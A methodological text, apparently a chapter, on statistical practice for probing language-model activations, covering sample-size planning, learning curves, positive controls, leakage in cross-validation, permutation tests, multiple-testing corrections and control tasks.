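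*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) is a rare example of an interpretability study with a planned sample size. The researchers tested whether the individual units of newer image networks are easier for people to understand. Participants saw images that strongly activated a unit, then had to pick which of two new images would activate it more. The researchers first ran a pilot on themselves and their lab colleagues with two networks. The share of correct answers differed by 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and they judged that any difference of at least 0.10 would matter in practice.

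Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that they would need 86 units per network to detect that difference with a false-positive rate of 1% and a power of 95%. The customary 5% and 80% would have required just under 40. They settled on 84 because that number divided evenly among participants who each completed 40 trials. They found little or no difference among most of the nine networks. That result is informative because they planned the sample size. With ten units per network, they would probably have found no significant difference whether or not one existed.

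### How much training data a probe needs

The number of training examples a probe needs depends on how clearly the activations encode the property, so no formula gives it. Researchers can estimate it with a *learning curve*. They hold the test set fixed and train probes on random subsets of increasing size, such as 25, 50, 100 and 200 scenarios. They repeat each size with several different subsets and plot the scores. The spread at each size shows how much the result depends on which examples the probe was trained on, which the test-set formulas leave out. If the curve is still rising at the largest size, the final score understates how well a probe could read the property from those activations.

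Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, reports that a probe's accuracy rose steeply with the number of training examples. He gave Google's Gemma-4-31B-it small puzzles, each describing a network of states with two possible opening moves, and trained probes on the activation just before the model answered A or B. One probe predicted which of twelve candidate states came first on the path the model was about to choose. Its accuracy was 39.4% with about 218 training puzzles, 62.1% with 421, and 75.2% with 852, compared with 8.3% by chance.

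The error rate fell from 0.606 to 0.379 to 0.248, so each doubling of the training set removed a little over a third of the errors. On that trend, the probe would pass 80% accuracy at around 1,200 puzzles. Three points are a weak basis for a forecast, but accuracy did keep rising. After Sion collected more data, a probe with a much larger training set scored 88.6% on new puzzles.

A probe's score on its training data helps show whether more examples would improve it. Some of Sion's earlier probes scored 80 to 93% on their training puzzles and only 24 to 31% on new ones. A gap like that means the probe has fitted peculiarities of its training examples, and more data or a stronger penalty may help. His main probe at that stage scored 7.1% in training and 3.0% on new puzzles, on a measure where chance was about 2.8%. Sion stopped its training early to limit overfitting, which kept the training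 score down, but a probe that barely fits its own training data usually has a problem that more examples of the same kind won't solve.

When examples are scarce, the choice between logistic regression and a difference of means matters too, although the two are closely related. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$, the fitted weights satisfy

$$\lambda w = \sum_i (y_i - p_i)\,x_i$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one, and $p_i$ is the probe's predicted probability. A very strong penalty keeps the weights close to zero, so every $p_i$ stays close to 0.5. With equal classes, the right-hand side is then proportional to the difference between the class means. A heavily penalised logistic probe and a difference of means will therefore point in nearly the same direction, and with little data a heavy penalty is often the best one.

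The evidence on whether to prefer a difference of means or a trained probe is mixed. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* uses a difference of means but reports that trained probes did slightly better at every training size tested, with 0.966 against 0.952 in the main comparison. In Bajwa and Poesio's study, which used about 245 training pairs for deception, the better method depended on which tokens they used. On the larger test set, logistic regression scored 0.706 against 0.654 for the difference of means when they averaged scores over all the tokens of the answer, but 0.554 against 0.669 when they used only the last token. A researcher with a few dozen examples can fit both with very little computation and report both results.

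Claims about very small training sets also require a careful count of all the labelled examples used. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* describes its direction as calibrated from ten labelled pairs, but the method uses more labelled pairs to choose the layer and the threshold. In the main comparison, the direction came from roughly 30 to 200 pairs per domain.

### Null results and positive controls

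When a probe fails to find a property, the activations may lack that information, or the probe may be unable to read it. A *positive control*, which is a second property that the activations almost certainly contain, helps to separate these explanations. The researcher tries to read it with the same method and the same amount of data. If the probe fails on the control too, its failure on the target doesn't show whether the activations contain the target property.

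Sion mainly asked whether activations contain information about the path the model does not take. His first probe had to identify a state on that path in both puzzles of a matched pair. It succeeded in 2.0% of pairs, while a baseline that used only simple features of the text and the model's choice succeeded in 19.5%. The sample had 293 pairs from 200 families of related puzzles, above the preset minimums of 180 and 100. But later checks showed that this type of probe could not reliably identify even states printed in the prompt. Its failure therefore could not show that the activations lacked the information, and testing it on more puzzles would not have helped.

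For the next experiment, Sion redesigned the puzzles and the probe. He decided in advance to interpret results about the unchosen path only if the probe identified the first state on the chosen path, the control, at least 80% of the time. On the first attempt, the control reached only 39.9%, so he classified the result as inconclusive. Accuracy for the unchosen path was 47.9%, where chance was 50%, which taken alone would look like evidence that the model did not represent that path. The learning curve above suggested that a shortage of training data was part of the problem.

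With 3,000 more puzzles and a layer chosen by its performance on the control, the probe passed the control with 88.6% accuracy. It reached 75.6% on a second control, predicting which path the model would continue along after its choice. Its accuracy on the unchosen path stayed at 52.1%, with an interval from 48.0% to 55.7%. This second null result is much more informative than the first because it makes an advantage of 10 points over chance implausible for this probe on these puzzles, though 3 points remains possible.

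As Sion acknowledges, a probe that passes a control may still miss a target that is present, because the target may be encoded more faintly or in a different form. The best controls are therefore about as hard to read as the target. For a null result on deception, a probe that can tell English from French is a poor control, since language is far easier to read from activations. A probe that can detect which of two characters the model is playing would be more convincing.

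### From the smallest useful effect to a stopping rule

Planning starts with the smallest effect that would change a decision, $\delta$. Suppose a company will add an activation probe to its monitoring only if the probe is at least 10 percentage points more accurate than its existing text classifier. Then $\delta$ is 0.10, regardless of the difference the researcher expects to find.

A pilot then supplies the other inputs, including how often exactly one method is right, how strongly results from the same scenario correlate, and what share of the examples will be usable. In Sion's redesigned experiment, for example, the model solved about 73% of the puzzles, and he excluded the rest. The pilot's estimate of the effect is a poor basis for planning, because small samples produce erratic estimates and researchers tend to pursue the encouraging ones.

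If exactly one method is right on 10 of 40 pilot scenarios, the disagreement rate is 25%, and the formula gives 7.85 × (0.25 − 0.01) / 0.01, or about 188 scenarios. But with so small a pilot, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 41%, which would require about 314. If only 73% of the scenarios turn out to be usable, the researcher must collect 258 in the first case and 430 in the second. A cautious researcher would plan for the larger figure, or re-estimate the disagreement rate partway through without looking at which method is ahead.

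Ruling something out based on a small pilot is also risky. Sion dropped his first model, Qwen3-4B, partly because it solved 9 of 16 easy puzzles, short of the 70% his rule required. A model that truly solves 80% of such puzzles would score below 70% on a set of 16 about one time in five. Qwen3-4B also did poorly on harder puzzles, so dropping it was probably right.

Power formulas cover only the final comparison, but a simulation can also include choosing a layer and a penalty, fitting the probe and grouping related examples. Card and colleagues describe the general method. The researcher specifies a process that generates data with the assumed effect, draws a dataset of the planned size and runs the intended test. She repeats this many times, and the power is the share of runs in which the result is significant and in the right direction. For a probing study, she can take activations from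 the pilot, shift the positive examples along a random direction until the classes differ by the smallest effect of interest, and run her complete analysis on each simulated dataset. If she resamples pilot examples, she must keep all copies of an example on the same side of the split, or the probe will be tested on examples it was trained on. With 1,000 repetitions, an estimated power of 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points.

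Running the same simulation with no effect checks the false-positive rate, and Sion found a serious error in his planned test this way. His matched puzzles had opposite correct answers, and he planned to count a pair as a success if the probe got both right. He assumed a chance level of 25%, as for two coin flips. But a probe that cannot detect the correct answers and tends to give opposite answers to the two puzzles gets both right half the time. When he simulated such a probe, the planned test gave a false positive every time. He replaced it with a test on single puzzles, using the average for each family. In 5,000 simulated datasets per scenario, the new test gave false positives 2.2 to 2.5% of the time, against an intended 2.5%.

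Finally, the researcher writes down when collection will stop. If she tests for significance after each of five equal batches and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, her false-positive rate is about 14% instead of 5%. She can avoid this by fixing the number of examples, or by collecting until the interval reaches a chosen width. She can also legitimately extend a study if her reason is unrelated to the result for the target. Sion collected more puzzles because the control had failed, and he evaluated the probe on families he had not used in the earlier analysis.

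A stopping rule can also lead a researcher to decide that the next study isn't worth running. After the 52.1% result, Sion considered a confirmatory test on about 600 new families. He estimated that the test would have only 35% power if the true advantage were about 2 points. Reaching 80% would have taken roughly three times as many families, so he ended the experiment.

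## Training and testing a probe with more features than examples

A researcher with 100 labelled prompts and activations of 4,096 numbers can almost always train a linear probe that classifies all 100 correctly, even if she assigned the labels by tossing a coin. Such a probe exists if some weights $w$ and constant $b$ make $w\cdot x_i+b$ equal 1 for every positive example and −1 for every negative one. This gives one equation per example, and the unknowns are the constant and one weight per feature. With $n$ examples and at least $n-1$ features, the equations have a solution for any labelling if the examples are in *general position* (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on).

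With enough features, a linear probe can separate its training examples however they are labeled. On a plane, a straight line can separate any one of three points from the other two, unless all three lie on one line. Four points are too many, because no straight line separates the classes if opposite corners of a square share a label. Separating a hundred examples under any labeling takes 99 dimensions, and a single layer supplies 4,096, so a researcher should expect perfect training accuracy with or without a signal.

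A difference of means involves no such fitting, but it has the same problem. Suppose the 4,096 numbers are independent noise with a variance of 1, and each class has 50 examples. Each example contributes a fiftieth of its own class mean, so its score along the difference of means includes its own squared length divided by 50. This term is about 82 in size, and it is positive for one class and negative for the other. The other 99 examples add noise with a standard deviation of about 13. The class averages are therefore more than 12 standard deviations apart on the training data, even though the classes don't actually differ. The features of real activations are correlated, which makes this gap smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

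### Penalties and fewer dimensions

When a probe can separate the training examples, logistic regression without a penalty has no best solution. Doubling all the weights and the constant moves every predicted probability closer to its label, so the fit keeps improving as the weights grow. Adding a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the loss stops this growth, because the penalty increases with the size of the weights. It favours probes that use many features a little over probes that rely heavily on a few features that match the training labels by chance.

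The researcher has to choose $\lambda$, usually by trying several values. Software often takes its inverse, $C$, so a small $C$ means a strong penalty. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* tried $C$ values of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and selected 0.01 for all five models. Because 0.01 was the smallest value tried, an even stronger penalty might have done better.

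Researchers can also reduce the number of dimensions. *Principal component analysis* rotates the activations so that the first new coordinate follows the direction in which the examples vary most, the second follows the direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. A hundred examples vary in at most 99 directions, so keeping 99 components loses nothing and leaves a probe with the squared penalty unchanged. Keeping fewer restricts the probe to the directions in which the examples vary most.

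Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how many labellings a linear classifier can separate. With 100 examples, it can separate half of all possible labellings in 49 dimensions, about 4% in 40, and almost none in 20. If a probe on 20 components fits its training labels perfectly, the fit probably reflects a real pattern, though not necessarily the intended property. But principal component analysis ignores the labels when it ranks components. The leading components may reflect the length or topic of a prompt, while a faint signal of deception may be in one that the researcher discarded.

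### Cross-validation, one leak at a time

Penalties and fewer dimensions improve a probe, but only examples outside the training data can measure how good it is. *K-fold cross-validation* lets a researcher use every example for both purposes, at different times. With 100 examples and five folds, she works as follows:

1. Shuffle the examples and divide them into five parts of 20, with equal numbers of each class.
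2. Train a probe on four parts and score it on the fifth.
3. Repeat this four more times, leaving out a different part each time.
4. Average the 100 results, each of which comes from a probe that did not train on that example.

Even a one-example difference between class sizes in the training data can distort a probe's measured accuracy. Suppose a researcher has 50 positives and 50 negatives, tests the probe by leaving out one example at a time, and the activations contain no signal. A heavily penalised probe then predicts whichever class is larger in its training data. When she leaves out a positive, 49 positives and 50 negatives remain, so the probe predicts a negative. The reverse happens when she leaves out a negative, so the probe's accuracy is 0% instead of the 50% expected by chance.

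The score also depends on how the examples are shuffled into folds. In *repeated cross-validation*, the researcher reshuffles the examples and reruns the whole procedure several times, then averages the scores. O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, separate the variance of a cross-validated score into one part from the draw of examples and another, split noise, from their assignment to folds. Repetition reduces only the split noise. If the draw contributes a standard deviation of 0.05 and the split contributes 0.02, the total standard deviation is 0.054 for a single run and still 0.050 for the average of 20 runs.

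Probes from different folds can score examples on different scales, so researchers usually calculate AUROC by comparing positives and negatives only within a fold. With 50 examples of each class, this covers 250 of the 2,500 possible pairs with ten folds and 500 with five. O'Connell and Speiser show that the resulting noise from how the data are split grows with the number of folds, which is a reason to use fewer folds or more repetitions when positives are scarce.

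Neither version helps if the data contain near-duplicates. When a paraphrase of a test prompt is in the training data, the probe can score well by using the topic alone. *Grouped cross-validation* keeps related examples, such as all paraphrases of a prompt or both members of a pair, in the same fold. The code-security study grouped its samples by software project because functions from one project resemble each other. The grouping should match the claim being tested. To support a claim about new templates, for example, all prompts from one template must stay in the same fold.

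The remaining leak comes from choices. If a researcher cross-validates 20 layers and reports the best score, the test examples have helped to pick the layer. *Nested cross-validation* repeats the choice inside every training part. Suppose she has 50 pairs of prompts, 20 layers and three penalties:

1. Set aside ten pairs as the outer test part.
2. Divide the other 40 pairs into four inner parts. For each of the 60 combinations of layer and penalty, train on three parts and score the fourth, in all four ways.
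3. Take the combination with the best average and train a new probe with it on all 40 pairs.
4. Score that probe once on the ten outer pairs.
5. Repeat with each of the other four outer parts, and average the five outer scores.

This takes 5 × (60 × 4 + 1) = 1,205 fits, which require little computation for a logistic regression on 100 examples. The selected layer can differ between outer folds without invalidating the result, because the result describes the whole procedure of choosing and training. If the selected layers include 7, 13 and 22, the study has only weak evidence that the signal sits at a particular depth. To get a final probe, the researcher runs the selection once more on all the data.

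| Step that leaks if it uses all the data | What the test part gives away | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting related examples at random | Topic, wording or author | Keep groups together |
| Choosing the layer, token or penalty | Which option was luckiest on it | Choose inside each training part |
| Selecting features by their link to the label | Which accidental patterns it contains | Select inside each training part |
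| Scaling, or finding principal components | Its averages and spread, but no labels | Fit on each training part only |

### The cost of picking the best layer

With 50 balanced test examples and no signal, the accuracy of a single probe has a standard deviation of √(0.25/50) = 0.071. The largest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. A researcher who reports the best of 20 independent layers can expect an accuracy of about 0.5 + 1.87 × 0.071 = 0.63. A single layer needs at least 32 correct answers out of 50 to pass the 0.05 cut-off, which happens by chance 3.2% of the time. The probability that at least one of the 20 layers passes is 48%.

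Real layers aren't independent, because each one adds to the same residual stream. If the accuracies of any two layers had a correlation of 0.8, the expected best accuracy would be about 0.56. With a correlation of 0.5, it would be about 0.59. The correlation is hard to know in advance, but a researcher can measure the inflation directly with a permutation test, which means shuffling the labels and rerunning the entire search. Researchers also rarely search over layers alone. The code-security search combined each layer with four ways of pooling tokens and three penalties, which made 12 versions per layer.

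That study also kept 152 samples out of the search. The selected configurations had cross-validated AUROCs between 0.831 and 0.846. On the separate samples, three models stayed within 0.02 of their cross-validated scores, but Devstral fell from 0.846 to 0.771 and Llama from 0.846 to 0.787. The two models with the highest cross-validated scores therefore fell the most, as would be expected if selection had inflated those scores. But an AUROC near 0.8 on 152 samples has a standard error of about 0.036, and the new samples came from other projects, so selection may explain only part of the drop.

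Neuroimaging researchers met the same problem. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, took recordings of a person viewing faces and places and inverted the labels in every second session, so that no method should have beaten 50% accuracy. He then ran almost 50 standard analyses that varied the classifier, the number of selected brain locations and the amount of smoothing. With all 12 sessions, the scores ranged from 44% to 52%. The best analysis reached 57% with six sessions and 71% with four. An analyst who tried them all on four sessions and published the best result would have reported a strong signal where there was none.

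### Which leaks matter most

Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, measured how much each kind of leak contributes. They generated 50 features of pure noise for between 20 and 1,000 examples, split equally between two classes, then kept the most promising features, tuned a classifier and tested it. They repeated this 50 times at each sample size with two methods, a flexible support vector machine and a logistic regression on the ten features that differed most between the classes.

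Selecting features and tuning settings on all the data before cross-validating pushed accuracy well above the 50% expected by chance. The bias was largest in small samples but persisted at 1,000 examples. Nesting both steps inside the cross-validation, or using a separate test set, gave accuracy around 50% at every sample size. Nesting only the tuning did not help much, because selecting features on all the data was enough to push accuracy above chance at every size. With only the feature selection nested, the support vector machine exceeded chance at 56% of the sample sizes and the logistic regression at 2%.

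For a linear probe, this suggests that choosing a penalty outside the nested cross-validation does little harm, but choosing individual neurons that way can invalidate a study's results. In a layer of 4,096 numbers, about 205 would differ between the classes at the 0.05 level by chance, and a probe on those 205 would appear accurate on every fold. Vabalas and colleagues also found that the bias grew with the number of features per example, up to the highest ratio they tried, 20. A hundred prompts with 4,096 features have a ratio of about 41. But the noise features in their study were independent, so the size of the bias may differ for activations.

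In 55 studies that used machine learning to identify autistic people, with a median of 80 participants, Vabalas and colleagues found that smaller studies tended to report higher accuracy, with a correlation of −0.70 between the logarithm of the sample size and the accuracy. Leaks like those in the simulations would produce this pattern, but so would journals that publish small studies only when the results are impressive. Participants in small studies may also be more alike, and so easier to classify.

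In *Represented but misread* (November 2026), Laubrock measured the effect of a much milder leak. He trained probes to tell human-written from AI-written German texts, using six base models and their post-trained versions. He grouped each human text with all the AI texts derived from it, so the 300 chat messages came from 61 groups. He held out whole groups in ten outer folds and chose the penalty by grouped cross-validation within each fold's training data.

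Laubrock's cross-validation was not fully nested, because he fitted the scaling and the principal components on the whole outer training part, including the examples that the inner loop used to compare penalties. He did not use the outer test examples in any of these steps. He then repeated the analysis with everything refitted inside each inner split. On the chat messages, this changed the probes' sensitivity, $d'$, by −0.03 on average, ranging from −0.20 to +0.12 across models. He computes $d'$ by converting the AUROC to a z-score and multiplying it by √2, so chance is 0. For a probe with an AUROC of 0.80, the average change would be a loss of 0.006, and the extremes would be a loss of 0.04 and a gain of 0.02.

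The changes went in both directions, so much of the variation probably came from the inner loops settling on different penalties. A small effect is also expected, since scaling and rotation never use the labels. The result therefore does not justify choosing a layer outside the nesting. Laubrock avoided that choice in his comparisons between models by always reading the layer two-thirds of the way through the network. Fixing a layer in advance adds no bias, but it may miss the depth at which the signal is clearest.

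### What the cross-validated score estimates

After cross-validation, a researcher usually trains a final probe on all her examples. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) show in *Cross-validation* that the cross-validated score is less close to this probe's accuracy than to the average accuracy of probes trained the same way on other samples of the same size.

Bates and colleagues proved this for ordinary linear regression. If two datasets have the same inputs but different random noise in the outcomes, cross-validation on the second is as informative about the error of the model fitted to the first as cross-validation on the first itself. The proof doesn't cover penalised classifiers. In their simulations with logistic regression, the cross-validation estimate correlated only weakly with the final model's own error, and the relationship was also weak in a further experiment with regularisation.

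If two teams use the same method to train probes on 100 prompts each from the same source, and get cross-validated accuracies of 76% and 82%, the second team has little reason to think its probe is better. Both teams have estimated how accurate the method is with samples of this size, and the average of their results would be a better estimate than either one.

Each probe in five-fold cross-validation also trains on 80 examples instead of 100, so the score tends to be slightly too low. This can matter when accuracy is still rising steeply with more data, as it was for Sion's puzzles. Using ten folds would raise the training size to 90.

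### Why the spread across folds is too narrow

Computing a standard error from 100 cross-validated results as if they were independent usually gives an interval that is too narrow, and so does estimating it from how much the fold averages differ. With ten folds, each probe trains on 90 examples and shares 80 of them with any other probe. If the sample is misleading, all ten probes therefore tend to be wrong together.

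The true variance of the average has three parts. With $n$ examples and $K$ folds,

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{a_1}{n} + \frac{n/K-1}{n}\,a_2 + \frac{n-n/K}{n}\,a_3$$

where $a_1$ is the variance of a single result, $a_2$ is the covariance between two results in the same fold and $a_3$ is the covariance between results in different folds. The usual standard error includes only the first part. For an accuracy of 80%, $a_1$ is 0.16. With 100 examples, ten folds and both covariances at 0.002, the variance is 0.0016 + 0.00018 + 0.0018 = 0.0036. The standard error is then 0.06 instead of 0.04, even though the correlation between results is barely above 0.01. This is the design effect again, with all 100 results in one group.

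The covariance $a_3$ is hard to estimate because an error that all the folds share doesn't show up in the differences between them. If a lucky sample raises every fold by three points, the average is off by three points but the spread is unchanged. *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* (Bengio and Grandvalet, 2004) proved that no formula based on a single run can estimate the variance without bias for every kind of data. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) points out that this result doesn't apply to independent repetitions of the whole procedure. But reshuffling the same 100 prompts measures only split noise, since every repetition uses the same lucky or unlucky sample.

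Bates and colleagues simulated a case with proportions similar to those of a probing study. They fitted a penalised logistic regression to 90 examples with 1,000 features, four of which carried the signal. Confidence intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. The intervals would have needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to achieve the intended 10%.

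To correct this, Bates and colleagues hold out one fold, run ordinary cross-validation on the rest, and compare the resulting estimate with the error on the held-out fold. They repeat this over many random splits and average the squared differences. They then subtract the part due to the held-out fold's small size, and the remainder estimates the squared error of cross-validation. In simulations like the one above, the corrected intervals missed the true error 13 to 14% of the time. The method takes about 1,000 times as many fits, though the example ran in about ten seconds on a personal computer. They call it "nested cross-validation", but it estimates uncertainty and doesn't choose a layer or penalty, so a study that uses the term should specify the procedure.

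Varoquaux measured the gap between apparent and actual error at several sample sizes. He simulated two classes that a linear classifier could tell apart with 75% accuracy, cross-validated a classifier on a small sample, and scored it on 10,000 new examples. He repeated this 1,000 times. The table gives half-widths of 90% ranges, in percentage points.

| Examples | Leave-one-out: apparent | Leave-one-out: actual | 50 random splits: apparent | 50 random splits: actual |
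|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 13.8 | 18.9 | 3.4 | 15.3 |
| 100 | 7.4 | 10.3 | 2.0 | 8.1 |
| 300 | 4.1 | 5.9 | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 2.1 |

The apparent errors are calculated from the spread across folds or splits. With leave-one-out, they are about 73% of the actual errors. With 50 random splits, each testing on 20% of the data, they are only about 26%, because the formula treats the overlapping splits as independent experiments. Adding more splits shrinks the apparent error further but barely changes the actual error.

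In Varoquaux's comparison, random splits gave somewhat more accurate estimates than leave-one-out. O'Connell and Speiser conclude that leave-one-out has the smallest variance of any k-fold scheme, and that random splitting adds noise that k-fold avoids. But their leave-one-out result requires certain conditions on the model, and Varoquaux measured a different quantity, the distance between each estimate and the accuracy of one fitted classifier.

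When Varoquaux replaced the trained classifier with an ideal one that needed no training, the errors in measured accuracy were about the same. Most of the uncertainty therefore came from scoring so few examples, and splitting them differently would not have removed it. His rule of thumb gives margins of error of ±15 percentage points for 30 examples, ±10 for 100, ±6 for 300 and ±3 for 1,000. The median sample was 89 in the 642 neuroimaging studies he collected from reviews and a literature search. By his rule, a probe with a cross-validated accuracy of 75% on 100 independent prompts could plausibly have a true accuracy between 65% and 85%, and related prompts would widen the range.

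### When to lock away a test set

With 100 examples, nested and grouped cross-validation is usually better than setting aside a final test set. Setting aside 20 examples would leave only 80 for training, and at 80% accuracy the 95% interval would be about ±18 points. With 600 examples, a researcher can set aside 200, still train on 400, and get an interval of about ±5.5 points at the same accuracy.

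A locked set also suits a claim about one particular probe, such as a monitor that a company plans to deploy. The researcher trains the probe, freezes it and scores it once. Because the test examples had no part in the training, the ordinary standard error is valid for that probe. But the estimate is less precise. In simulations by Bates and colleagues, holding out 20% of the data gave intervals more than twice as wide as the naive ones and about one and a half times as wide as the corrected ones.

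Locking away test examples is most useful when people make choices that code can't repeat. Nested cross-validation protects against bias from choosing a layer because the program chooses again in every fold. It can't repeat a decision to reword the prompts, drop some odd examples or change the definition of deception after a look at the results. A colleague can withhold the labels of the locked examples until the analysis is final, much as some clinical trials hide part of the labels from the statistician.

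The two methods also work well together, as in the code-security study, which used cross-validation to develop the probe and untouched examples to score it. The untouched examples should consist of whole groups, for the same reason as the folds. They should also be used only once, because a researcher who scores 20 layers on them and keeps the best can again expect a score of 0.63 from noise alone. Retraining the probe on all the examples after the test makes the published interval slightly too narrow for the new probe, but in simulations by Bates and colleagues the effect was too small to matter in practice.

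## Comparing the probe with the right baseline

Cross-validation can give a researcher a fair score, but she still has to choose a baseline to compare it with, usually chance. A score clearly above chance rules out luck in the draw of examples. The probe may still be picking up the length of the prompt, a telltale word, or something that any network would preserve from its input, and each of these explanations needs its own baseline.

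| Baseline | Explanation it removes | Explanations it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Luck, including luck from searching many layers | Any real difference between the classes, such as length or wording |
| Control task | The probe memorised a label for each word or template | Shortcuts that also work on new words and templates |
| Random directions | Almost any direction at this layer separates the classes | The search for a good direction, and all shortcuts |
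| Surface features | The tested feature, such as prompt length, accounts for the score | Every feature left untested, and combinations of them |
| A classifier on the text alone | The label is easy to predict from the wording | A stronger text classifier might have done as well |
| A network with random weights | Any network of this architecture preserves enough of the input | The probe may track another learned property that goes with the label |

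### Shuffled labels

In a permutation test, the researcher shuffles the labels and reruns the whole analysis $B$ times, including any choice of layer and penalty. If $b$ of the shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+b}{B+1}$$

If 12 of 999 shuffles reach the real score, the p-value is 13/1,000, or 0.013. The formula adds 1 because the real labelling is one of the possible orders. If no relation exists, the real score is equally likely to take any rank among the $B+1$ scores, so with 19 shuffles it ranks first one time in 20. The p-value therefore can't fall below $1/(B+1)$, which is 0.05 for 19 shuffles, about 0.01 for 100 and 0.001 for 999.

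*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) found that genetics software often used $b/B$ instead. With 20 shuffles and a cut-off of 0.05, that mistake raises the false-positive rate to 2/21, or 9.5%. It does more harm when there are many tests. If a researcher tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 genes will get a p-value of exactly zero even if none has any effect, and no later correction can remove a zero. Testing each of the 4,096 numbers in a layer this way would produce about four zeros. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula with the added 1 is exact under certain conditions, including that the shuffles all differ from each other and from the original. If shuffles can repeat, the formula gives p-values that are slightly too large.

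If all prompts from a scenario share a label, the researcher should also shuffle labels between whole scenarios. Shuffling the labels of single prompts would treat them as more independent than they are, so the shuffled scores would vary too little and the p-value would be too small. With six scenarios, three deceptive and three honest, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels. A probe retrained with every label reversed has the same cross-validated accuracy, so the real score always ties with at least one other. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.1, however many prompts each scenario has.

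### Correcting for many layers and features

Suppose the p-value of 0.013 belongs to the best of 20 layers, and the researcher computed it from that layer alone. To account for choosing the best of 20, she scores all 20 layers on every shuffle and keeps the highest score. If this maximum equals or exceeds the best score on the real data in 94 of 999 shuffles, the p-value is 95/1,000, or 0.095, and the evidence is much weaker than it looked. She can compare every other layer's real score with the same 999 maxima. With a cut-off of 0.05, the probability of any false positive among the layers is then at most 5%.

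The *Bonferroni correction* offers the same protection with a simpler calculation. It multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, which here gives 20 × 0.013 = 0.26. It is stricter than using the maximum because it ignores the correlation between layers. With 80 layers, a layer needs a p-value of at most 0.05/80 = 0.000625, which takes at least 1,599 shuffles, whereas 19 can be enough for the maximum.

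Methods that control the *false-discovery rate* are more lenient, because they limit the expected share of false positives among the reported findings instead of the probability of any false positive. The most common is the Benjamini-Hochberg method. The researcher sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times $q/m$, where $q$ is the share of false positives she will accept. She reports that test and all those ranked before it. Suppose ten layers have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018, 0.024, 0.06, 0.15, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. At 5%, the first two pass Bonferroni and the first five pass Benjamini-Hochberg. The lenient method suits screening thousands of features that a researcher will test again. The maximum is better for a claim that one particular layer carries the signal.

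In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis, without any correction, found places in its brain that appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recreates the effect in a version of BERT, an early transformer, with entirely random weights. Across 300 film reviews, many components of the network's activations correlated with whether a review was positive, with uncorrected p-values below 0.05. The correlations were weak, and according to the paper, either kind of correction should remove them.

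Multiple testing is a particular concern with *sparse autoencoders*, networks that re-express each activation as a combination of many learned features, only a few of which are active at once. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls the false-discovery rate with *knockoffs*, artificial copies of the features that imitate their correlations but have no link of their own to the label. He trains one penalised logistic regression on the originals and copies together, then subtracts the size of each copy's weight from that of its original. If a feature doesn't help predict the label, its copy should be equally likely to have the larger weight. The number of copies whose weights are larger by at least a given margin therefore estimates how many originals have weights larger by that margin through chance.

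Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active of 32,768 features in Pythia-70M, a small open model, on 4,096 sentences from film reviews. He selected 129 at a target false-discovery rate of 10%. That rate is guaranteed only if the synthetic copies he compared the features with match the features' true distribution. He built the copies as if the features followed a bell curve, but some of the selected features were inactive on about 95% of sentences, so they don't follow one. He also concluded that the other 75% of the tested features carry no signal about sentiment. That doesn't follow, because a feature can miss the threshold if its signal is weak or if the regression gave the weight to a correlated feature.

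### Control tasks

A shuffled-label test can't detect memorisation that helps with the real labels. If "cat" is always a noun, a probe can learn that label for "cat" without learning anything about nouns. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can achieve this way. They gave every distinct word a random label and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn this *control task* only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They define *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

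A linear probe on ELMo, a 2018 language model, identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and scored 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8% on the same two tasks, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The two probes were about equally accurate on parts of speech, but the larger one could have done almost as well by memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units raised its selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy.

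The control score depends on the activations as well as the probe, which makes selectivity harder to interpret. Hewitt and Liang found that ELMo's second layer gave slightly lower accuracy than the first on parts of speech, at 96.6%, but higher selectivity, at 31.4. They suggest that word identity may be easier to read from the first layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a similar problem with a method that obtains labels by prompting. It scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. It had the lowest selectivity in the comparison, although the paper's other evidence suggested the opposite ranking. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the design of the control task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label, so the best strategy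 is to memorise each word's label, and the task hardly resembles real language.

A good control task tests for the shortcut that the data make possible. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether inserting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will recover the correct answer. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone doesn't explain their scores.

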